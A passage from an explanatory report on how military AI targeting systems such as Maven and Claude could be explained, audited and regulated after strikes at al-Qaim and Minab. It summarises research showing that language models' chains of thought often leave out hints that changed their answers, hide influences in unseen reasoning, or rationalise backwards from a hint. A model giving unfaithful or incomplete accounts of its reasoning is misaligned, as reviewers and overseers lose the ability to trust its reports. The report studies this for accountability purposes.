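The article, which Air Force Times also carried, gives no source for that sentence. The closest match is a Guardian report that, according to The Decoder, described Palantir's system as using automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That claim is weaker because it concerns the system rather than Claude, and because software that only checked buildings against a no-strike list might fit the description. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, repeats the claim about legality but says only that the Pentagon "reportedly" does this.

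The claim about ranking has better support, but accounts conflict. The Washington Post's story, carried by other papers, including The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), attributed the claim to three unnamed people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) instead describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven itself suggests targets and helps staff compare ways of striking them. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that two sources confirmed the Pentagon used Claude, but that the Pentagon has not said exactly how.

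CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes several tools that run on language models. The tools let staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants, and look up the policy on sharing intelligence with allies. None is described as drafting justifications for strikes. But one, Maven Logic, lets users build their own language-model functions without writing code, so a unit could have made a drafting tool that no Palantir document mentions.

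Claude's use in the war is therefore well supported, but its role in ranking is disputed, and there is very little evidence that it did legal drafting. Reviewers may still have to deal with legal texts written by language models before long. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says language models came to American targeting later than machine vision, and Albergotti reports that Palantir expects their role to grow.

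### Why a reviewer would trust it

A machine-drafted justification would look like the record that was missing at al-Qaim. It would have a date, name the building, cite intelligence reports and, unlike a heat map, set out an argument that anyone could follow without an expert to interpret it.

Some of that trust would be deserved. If a commander read the text before approving the strike, it is evidence of what the commander knew. But it may not describe how the model arrived at its recommendation.

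Many AI researchers similarly assume that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, is a true account of its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on the technique. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers rely on this assumption, including 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems.

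### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, then switch to C when researchers add a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. The added line probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. If it gives only a chemical argument for C, the explanation is at best incomplete.

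Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer should not take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

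Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. An army therefore cannot assume that a newer or larger model gives more faithful reasons, and has to test the one it uses.

Models acknowledged hints that pointed to an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, less often than any other kind of hint. A target folder could easily contain something similar, such as a note that the building was on last week's list. Another kind of hint, a tag in the question's metadata, resembles a database label reading "validated". These comparisons are loose because the studies used exam questions, not intelligence files.

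The published rates also depend heavily on what researchers count.

| Study | Cases counted | Where the hint had to appear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The hint changed the answer | Chain of thought | 25% and 39% for two models |
| Young, *Lie to Me* | The hint changed the answer | Chain of thought | 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models |
| Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | The model gave the hinted wrong answer | Hidden reasoning and final answer, counted separately | 87.8% in the reasoning, 32.8% in the answer |
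| Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* | Every question with a hint | The model's response | 20.7% across 11 models |

Mehta's figure, which looks the worst, includes cases in which the model ignored the hint and had less reason to mention it. For example, a model might follow the hint in 20 of 100 questions, and mention it in 15 of those 20 and in 5 of the other 80. The rate would be 75% if only the 20 questions were counted, and 20% if all 100 were.

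Deciding what counts as a mention is just as hard. Young cites a comparison in which three automated methods judged the same 10,276 cases and gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about what a user or expert believed, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider even a modest amount of it dangerous.

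### The reasoning that the reader doesn't see

Many models write a long hidden chain of thought and then a short answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the chain of thought and the answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
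| Hidden reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which only the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%, depending on the model. It was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in the first study, so that model's hidden reasoning usually mentioned the hint but its answers rarely did. A summary in a target folder corresponds to the answer, so reviewers who have only the folder could miss an influence that appears in the model's hidden reasoning. They also need the hidden reasoning, which is available only if someone stored it.

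Searching for keywords misses paraphrases, as Young acknowledges, but it can also overcount. The keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. The 87.8% for hidden reasoning may therefore be too high.

Investigators could ask a model about its reasons afterwards, as they would ask a witness. Mehta questioned models in this way, asking whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of cases, the models said they had noticed a hint, and Mehta concludes that they had perceived the hints and chosen not to report them. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because leading questions encourage models to say yes.

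In another of Mehta's experiments, models instructed to look for hints and report them did so every time a hint was present. But they also reported hints in 68.2% of control questions that contained none. The instruction also made them less accurate and more likely to follow the hints. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

An army that instructed its model to list every influence on a recommendation could therefore get a long list that includes invented items. An answer given to investigators months later is even weaker evidence, since the model would be generating new text from whatever they gave it.

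### What a faithful account would have to do

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. A reviewer could apply them to a model that ranks a warehouse third on a target list and cites army trucks at the gate in its reasoning.

| Condition | What it requires | How the warehouse text could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | The stated steps make a difference to the answer | The model ranks the warehouse third even if the reasoning says there were no trucks |
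| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | The model had settled on the ranking because of last week's list, and the reasoning only rationalises it |
| Completeness | The text includes every critical cause | The trucks mattered, but so did a "validated" label that the text leaves out |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or law | The text treats any building near an army truck as a lawful target |

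Completeness requires a description of only the important causes, not every internal calculation. The paper is less clear about soundness, which it includes among four jointly necessary conditions but also says is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second position makes more sense for an after-action review. If the model treats every building near an army truck as a target, a text that reveals this is faithful and very useful, however bad the reasoning.

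A text can also fail in more than one way at once. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from Anthropic's research, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to numbers that fit. A model could write a justification for a strike in the same way if the request made clear that the building was already expected to be on the list.

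### When the text does tell you something

The hint tests mostly use questions that a model can answer with little or no written reasoning, so the reasoning it writes can easily have no effect on the answer. On harder tasks, the model may need to write out intermediate steps and use them.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to predict its final answer partway through its reasoning. They also had a second language model judge from the written text alone whether the first had reached an answer. On easier questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance, and both methods improved as the reasoning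 went on.

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, where zero would mean that the text kept pace with the probe. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the gap fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the text can lag behind the probe even on harder questions. Passages where a model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, which suggests that they reflected real changes inside the model.

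*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites other work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the importance of each step directly, by having models continue many times from just before the step and from just after it. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model checked its own work read almost alike. One made no difference, but in the other the model found a sign error, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

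Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The text can therefore contain the step that determined the answer without showing which step it was. A human reviewer who picks the most convincing sentence in a justification may well do no better.

Target work probably includes some tasks that need written reasoning and some that don't. A model may need none to rank an entry labelled "Revolutionary Guard naval base" above one labelled "barracks". It might need written reasoning to work out from five conflicting reports whether a wall separates a school from a base, and the chain of thought would deserve more attention in that case.

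Research cited by Boppana and colleagues has found that an incomplete explanation can still help predict what a model will do. If the stated reason for the site's high rank is that it belongs to the Guards' navy, reviewers can check whether the model also ranks other naval sites high. If it does, they know which entries to recheck first, even if the explanation left out some other influence.

### Looking inside the model

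Researchers have two main ways to examine a model's internals directly. One is to use probes, which can show that a model had effectively settled on an answer before writing its reasons, but not why. Probes also take work to build. Boppana and colleagues collected activations from every layer at every word or part of a word, and simpler probes performed close to chance. Their probes chose between four possible exam answers. To build one for target rankings, investigators would need many recorded runs of the same model on similar folders.

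Attribution graphs come closer to an explanation by tracing which internal features, or patterns of activity, contributed to an output. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model had combined a rough estimate, resembling a lookup table, with more precise addition. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it instead described adding the digits and carrying the one.

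The Anthropic team said in 2025 that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that understanding the result took hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words. A target folder could run to many pages. Boppana and colleagues note that such tools scale poorly to long texts, and that repeated resampling can require too much computation with very large models. Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations at each step, so a chain of thought with 300 steps would need about 15,000.

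Access would be an even bigger obstacle for outside investigators. The researchers could probe DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS because their weights are public. Claude's weights are private, and the military ran it on classified networks, so journalists and UN investigators could not submit a test question to that system. Scientific American raises the question of whether anyone at Anthropic could say precisely where Claude's analysis ends and targeting begins. Examining a particular output would require access to both the model's weights and the classified folder, so Anthropic's engineers and military investigators may have to work in the same secure room.

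The version of Claude that the military used on 28 February might also no longer be available. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military uses, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, CSIS reports. If the military did not archive that version, reviewers could not replay anything Claude wrote about Minab.

### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

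Reviewers can get most of what they need from a machine-written text without looking inside the model. In this invented example, a language model has written five sentences about the warehouse for the warehouse's target folder.

| Sentence | What a reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|
| "Images from 3 May show two army trucks at the north gate." | The images |
| "Callers on 1 May discussed deliveries to the site." | The recordings and their translation |
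| "No protected building lies within 200 metres." | The no-strike list as it stood that day, and a current map |
| "The warehouse is a lawful target because it stores weapons for the enemy." | The evidence of weapons, and the law |
| "The trucks are the main reason for its high rank." | Nothing in the folder |

An analyst can check the first three in an afternoon if the sources still exist. For example, she might listen to the recordings and find that the callers were talking about flour. A military lawyer can assess the fourth. No document could confirm the fifth, which is about the model itself.

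Investigators with a copy of the model can test the fifth sentence by changing the folder and running the model many times, since language models often produce different text on each run. Suppose the model ranks the warehouse in the top ten in 90 of 100 runs with the full folder, in 88 without the report about the trucks, and in 30 without a line saying that the warehouse was on last week's list. The drop to 88 could easily be chance, but the drop to 30 is too large for that. Last week's list was the main cause of the ranking, and the summary did not mention it.

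The first four sentences could still all be true, and the strike could still be lawful. Legal advice normally works this way. Maurer's *Hypothetical Legal Review of Narcotrafficking Strikes* is a mock version of the reviews that American military lawyers give commanders, and it applies real law to public facts and stated assumptions. Such a review argues that a strike would or would not be lawful on those facts. The argument is no weaker if the commander first thought of the target for some other reason, and nobody would read it as an account of how the target was chosen.

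It is easy to read a machine-drafted justification that way because the same system may have produced the ranking. In the warehouse case, a lawyer could accept the argument about stored weapons, while a learning review could conclude that the model keeps old targets on the list regardless of the latest evidence. The same flaw could keep another building on the list even if it had no trucks outside and no weapons inside.

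A good legal argument does not protect anyone if its facts are wrong. A justification drafted from the old Minab entry could have relied on the correct premise that an enemy naval facility is a military objective. A reviewer who checked only the reasoning would have found no error.

Lawyers can also test whether a model's favourable justification is evidence that a strike was lawful. They could give the model 100 folders for targets that human lawyers had rejected, with the rejections removed, and count how many persuasive justifications it writes. If it writes 85, its justification for striking the warehouse is almost worthless as evidence. If it writes only five, and also justifies striking most of the targets that the lawyers accepted, its drafts could be a useful second check even if they never show what caused a ranking.

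## What the rules require to be recorded and explained

Lawyers can test a machine-drafted justification, and engineers can replay a detector, only if somebody has kept the inputs, the software and a log of what people did. The main rules that bind armies require little of this record-keeping, and none requires anyone to explain why a model produced a particular output. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed a duty to keep such records, but Congress had not enacted it by mid-November.

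| Rule in force | What it requires | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Human judgment before an attack; an investigation of suspected war crimes afterwards | Yes, though states have not all joined the same treaties |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Logs, human oversight and an explanation for people affected | Not on armies; on high-risk police uses from December 2027 |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | Methods, data sources and documents that staff can audit | As department policy, in general terms |
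| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Human judgment; technology that staff can audit and explain | Inside the department, for weapons |
| Pentagon civilian harm policy, 2023 | An assessment of the harm and a minimum record of the case | Inside the department, where officials have stopped carrying out parts of it |

### What the law of war implies about evidence

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined but accepts that it must take feasible precautions. The treaty does not prescribe a method of verification, so a planner who checks a building against a recent satellite photograph may meet the duty without knowing why software put the building on her list. Even a perfect explanation of why the software listed it would not, without other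 evidence, verify that the building is military.

Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that these duties assume an attacker can foresee how a system will perform. It lists five things that can prevent such foresight: a model that people cannot interpret, missing information about its data, interactions between the parts of a larger system, secrecy, and poor procedures such as a lack of documentation, training or time. Explanation methods mainly help with the first.

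Human Rights Watch concludes that users cannot comply with the law if they cannot tell when an output is unreliable. This conclusion is too strong for users who know from tests how often a detector errs in similar terrain and can check its output against other evidence. But it is hard to see how users with neither test results nor other evidence could verify a target.

States must investigate suspected war crimes after an attack. The law does not list the evidence they must collect, but the duty to investigate gives them a reason to keep records, because some of what a commander knew may have come from a screen.

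Records also matter when nobody has committed a crime. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) imagines a case in which officers consult a language model about targets. Under pressure, they word their requests urgently, which leads the model to prioritize speed over accuracy. Nobody noticed this effect in testing. After a month, an outside group reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. Kwik regards the first errors as a genuine accident, but argues that the spirit of the law requires armies to take feasible steps to prevent a repetition once they can know the cause.

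Reviewers would need the officers' exact requests to find that cause. They could then rewrite the requests in a calm tone, run them again and count the errors. Kwik presents his scheme of repeated assessment as best practice, not settled law, so an army that deleted the requests would not clearly have broken any rule.

### Why no treaty sets a standard

States wrote the main treaties on attacks long before armies used machine learning to find targets, and the treaties regulate what attackers do with whatever information they have. Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. States could in principle use these reviews to require explainable software, but Kwik notes that lawyers still disagree about whether decision-support systems count as means or methods of warfare.

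The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and monitors the law of war, has proposed something close to a standard for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander would have to know what the weapon is likely to do, but an engineer would not have to work out afterwards why it picked a particular truck. The Red Cross has also argued that decision-support software should help people make legal judgments and must not replace them.

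UN talks also treat the two kinds of system separately. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group, which was mandated to report to a review conference in November 2026, works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. For other military AI, a General Assembly resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used them to call for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states require, among other things, explainability and traceability. Informal exchanges cannot impose such a requirement. Earlier international declarations on military AI mostly commit states to "responsible" use, which the organisation considers too vague.

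### Europe's duty to explain, which leaves out armies

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains an explicit right to an explanation, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to police, and its list of high-risk uses includes some police profiling tools and systems for dispatching emergency services. A gunshot sensor that sends out patrol cars would probably count as high-risk. A camera system that alerts a school is a harder case, because the school decides whether to call the police.

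Makers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and must know about automation bias. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, although other laws can restrict this right.

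If the Kenwood alert had happened in Europe and the Act had covered it, police might have met this duty by telling the boys that a camera alert led the principal to call and that officers responded to a report of a weapon. It is not clear that they would have had to find out whether the software reacted to the bag or to Allen's hand. The boys sued about 13 months after the alert. A police force that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then, unless an earlier inquiry had preserved them.

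The high-risk duties for these uses were originally due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", means that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documents should be open to audit. This standard applies to the system as a whole, so an engineer could have had complete documentation for Maven's detectors without knowing whether one of them found the target at al-Qaim.

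Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, is more specific. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive also calls for technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit and explain. This requirement, too, covers how the weapon works in general and does not oblige anyone to explain a particular result.

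The directive also barely covers software that advises people. Senior officials would have to approve a drone that chose trucks to attack by itself, but not a program that recommended 1,000 targets to officers who then fired ordinary missiles. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that extending the directive to such programs would be a "big change".

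The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directives, so they are easier to change than a law would be. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The civilian harm policy requires an inquiry into the harm, but the minimum record it requires for each case does not include software. According to Military Times, the Pentagon also does not have to mention AI in its annual casualty reports to Congress. The inspector general's May 2026 review found that staff had been lost, that the civilian harm database had lost funding, and that the senior steering committee no longer met. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run a centre that analyses civilian harm and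 trains staff to prevent it.

These losses make faults in software harder to find, because reviewers can spot a pattern of errors only by comparing many cases. The steering committee would also have been an obvious body to decide that case records should name any software involved.

### What witnesses told Congress in September

In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but cannot advance bills, heard evidence on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wanted tests to cover whether people could trace decisions throughout a system's life and whether operators could interrupt the system under realistic time pressure.

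Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, advised legislators to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. He thought they should worry less about how autonomous it is. He warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, wanted the Pentagon to collect data from its operations and review whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. This would partly avoid Chapa's difficulty, because reviewers could count how many of 500 recommendations were correct even if nobody could reconstruct an individual recommendation. Each strike's record would need to show whether software suggested the target, and Airwars had no such records for Somalia.

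Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI's involvement to the yearly casualty reports. The change would be easy to make, but it would depend on the underlying records. For al-Qaim, the Pentagon could have entered "no indication that AI was used".

### The HALO Act and the defence bill

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets. The military would have to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a later compliance review.

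The bill does not define "decision logic". For the Patriot of 2003, it could mean the written criteria for identifying a missile. For a neural network, it could mean the stored weights and threshold, which investigators can use to replay the decision. But an army might claim that it met the duty by noting that the model gave a truck a score of 0.91, and that note would be nearly useless. The bill also sets no minimum time for keeping the records. Because the records are meant for checking compliance, an army might discard details that only a learning review would need, such as near misses.

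The bill would require technology and data sources to be "explainable to the greatest extent possible" by staff with the right clearance, but designers could argue that very little explanation was possible with a large network. Its other provisions are firmer. It would make the 2020 principles binding for the weapons it covers and hold a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI had contributed. The Pentagon would also send Congress after-action reports every six months on significant uses of AI, with a detailed account of any incident that killed or injured civilians.

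The bill had one sponsor and was waiting in the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *US SB4697* (2026). The committee put similar language into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly. The committee's text would require records of target selection data and logic, and a central repository of system failures and near misses.

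Kelly's amendment would write the human-judgment rule of Directive 3000.09 into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Quiver Quantitative's *s 4682*, a summary of Kelly's separate bill, explains this as an operator's ability to understand and supervise an autonomous weapon and to intervene in its operation. An operator can do all three during an attack without leaving a record that would let someone else explain the attack a year later.

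The Senate text may have the same gap as the directive. PolicyRisk's *S4707* (2026), a summary of the Coons and Reed bill, lists non-weapon systems among the exemptions from the bill's review rules. By contrast, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon write rules for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including the development of targets. That clearly describes Maven, but the published account mentions guidelines, not a record of each decision. Negotiators would close much of the gap if they applied the Senate's record-keeping requirement to the systems in the House committee's text.

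Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate House bill from members of both parties. It would require commanders, for the first five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This check might not have prevented Minab, because the old database entry was itself such a source. A commander could have checked Maven's recommendation against the same wrong record and found that they agreed. The rule would protect more people if the second source also had to be recent and independent of the one the AI used.

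None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, including a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, a vote to open debate on the Senate's version had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action against Iran, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the AI provisions.

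After the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle it together with defence spending, which had a deadline of 11 December. If the bill is not settled before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

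### Al-Qaim and Minab under the HALO Act

Even if the HALO Act had been in force before both strikes, it might not have covered the software. Its record duty exempts systems that are not weapons and systems that only identify potential targets. The Maven detectors that Moore described suggested possible targets for people to check, so they seem to fit the second exemption. The Maven Smart System is closer to a weapon system because it ranks targets and passes on fire orders, but the Pentagon could still call it planning software. The drafters may have meant to include it, since they refer to AI that recommends targets and courses of action, but they would need to narrow the exemptions to make sure.

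The table assumes that the duty did apply and that staff followed it.

| What a review needs to know | Al-Qaim | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone used AI, and what it showed | Whether a detector suggested the target, and who accepted the suggestion | When Maven recommended the site, and who approved it |
| The inputs, version and settings | The image, if it counts as "target selection data"; the version and threshold, if they count as "decision logic" | The old entry as Maven received it, but probably not the analyst's 2019 note in another tool |
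| Why the inputs gave that output | Not in the record, but open to testing if the military kept the model | The same, though the wrong entry may explain most of it |
| Whether it was reasonable to rely on it | How analysts handled the suggestion, but not how often the detector erred in such terrain | Perhaps who saw a warning and overrode it, but not why staff thought Maven checked for old data |

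The recording duty would have made the greater difference at al-Qaim, where the military could not say whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore described. A record would have shown whether it was and whether a detector was involved, but not why nobody noticed a student in the street or whether planners had accepted the risk of killing him. His family might still have learned nothing new, because the bill does not require the military to release the records.

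In the Minab case, Pentagon investigators have already interviewed people ranging from planners to launch crews. A log would mainly help them check those accounts, especially on who saw the warnings. The log would start when staff entered the site into Maven, years after analysts first failed to correct the database.

Another clause of the HALO Act might have helped before the missiles were launched. It would require systems to give operators timely feedback on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs". Some staff at Central Command wrongly believed that Maven already did something like this. The bill would have required somebody to build this feature, although commanders could still have ignored the feedback.

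The exemptions do not cover the reports due to Congress every six months, so the Pentagon might have had to report on both operations even if Maven had been exempt from the record-keeping requirement. But without a record, it might again have been unable to tell whether AI had contributed to al-Rawi's death.

### Secrecy, speed and cost

A detailed record of how software finds launchers would help an enemy hide them, which is a good reason to restrict access. The HALO Act does this by providing for explanations to cleared staff, but the military must still keep a record for cleared investigators to examine. Secrecy also leaves victims and reporters dependent on what the military chooses to release. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporting and whistleblowers. The Pentagon could at least disclose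 whether AI contributed to a strike that killed civilians. At al-Qaim, an enemy would have learned little from that disclosure, because Moore had already said publicly that Maven helped to find targets that night.

Some of those who raise the objection from speed also want new rules. Coons and Reed (2026) warn in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that China and Russia are rapidly adding AI to their forces and that the United States could lose its advantage if it fails to keep up, but they also write that "speed must be matched with care". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he favoured oversight but feared that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

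Logging need not slow anyone down, because software can save the inputs and the time of each click while people work. Checking a target does take time, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot excuse skipped precautions by pointing to time pressure that it created itself. The argument is strong for Minab, because the administration had weeks to plan and the United States and Israel chose when to attack. It is weaker for a crew facing an incoming missile. The HALO Act accordingly exempts some missile defences if nobody could reasonably foresee deaths or serious injuries. But the exemption covers records as well as approvals, even though Patriot crews on missile defence killed three allied airmen in 2003. Legislators could exempt such crews from the approvals and still require the log.

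The HALO Act's deadline is a more serious problem for commanders. Roughly a year after enactment, the Pentagon would have to stop using any covered system that it could not certify as compliant. If Maven were one of those systems, every combatant command could lose it at once, possibly during a war. The bill also requires a justification for any continued use while engineers fix the system, which is hard to reconcile with an order to stop immediately. A waiver with a fixed end date would be clearer.

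Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each of the 1,000 targets hit on the first day in Iran needed 10 gigabytes of images, documents and logs, the total would be 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. If a detector takes up 50 gigabytes and engineers retrain it every night, storing a year of versions takes about 18 terabytes. Secure storage costs more than ordinary storage, and long drone videos would add a good deal, but both expenses are small compared with the cost of a missile campaign.

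Staff cost more, because somebody has to keep old versions of the software working, run the replays and compare cases. The Senate committee's bill would give the Pentagon's operational testing office new duties, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

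## Whether explanation should be required, and what experiments with soldiers show

The HALO Act would require AI weapons to be as explainable as possible. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that such requirements are based on expecting too much of explanations. He thinks engineers need explanations to design and repair systems, but soldiers mostly need to know how a system will behave.

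### The argument against a requirement

Wood starts with weapons that armed forces have used for decades and that contain no AI, such as anti-radiation missiles, or automatic guns that assess an incoming threat mainly by its speed and heading. A soldier needs to know when such a weapon will work and when it is likely to cause an accident, and can learn this in training without being able to explain each shot as an engineer would. For Wood, responsible use therefore depends on predictability. The case of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado partly supports him. The battery's criteria were written down, but that did not help a crew whose training had barely covered false alarms.

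Learned models are harder to predict, but Wood thinks critics exaggerate the difference. He gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, and the same is true of a soldier who goes in. Users need to know how the drone responds to a given situation, and developers can learn much of this by testing it in many conditions.

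Wood then asks who would read an explanation during an attack. Nobody would if the weapon operates without supervision. A supervisor with a few seconds could read only a short explanation, which might omit the factor behind a mistake. Short explanations can also be meaningless. He cites a heat map meant to show why a classifier classified a picture of a dog as a possible Siberian husky, which looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

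Wood would rather give each system a handler who has trained with it, just as combat dogs have handlers. A dog's handler cannot read its mind but can tell when it is likely to misbehave. Wood recognises six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, who sniffs faster when he knows there is food nearby. Knowing this would hardly help a stranger, who does not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and that, because a system seems to explain itself, they will hand it to people who barely know it.

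The comparison with dogs is weaker for the software in the Gaza and Iran cases. Companies have retrained Maven's algorithms overnight, while a dog's habits don't change that fast. A handler also sees whom the dog bites, but staff who approve names or buildings from a list may never find out which ones were wrong, especially if nobody checks after the strike. They can therefore work with a system for months without learning when it fails, so they would need test results for each new version.

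Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to miss some real targets to avoid hitting wrong ones. The officers who described Lavender said the army lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets.

### The reasons a commander has to give

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, makes the opposing case in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The law often requires people to give reasons. A police officer has to state the grounds for an arrest, and whether an attack was lawful often depends on whether the attacker's explanation is true. Sullivan argues that commanders cannot give a proper explanation if part of their reasoning took place inside a model that nobody understands.

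He applies this to the three main rules on attacks. Under the rule of distinction, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but there is no agreed definition of direct participation. The US Navy's legal handbook tells combatants to make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. Commanders can hardly do that if they do not know which facts led the software to flag a person.

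Proportionality is even harder because it requires comparing two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage. Sullivan accepts that software may estimate the harm accurately. But military advantage changes with the course of the war, and Germany has said that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. If a system combined both into one recommendation, the commander would not know how it had weighed them. On precautions, Sullivan writes that it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information the recommendation is based on and how the system weighed it.

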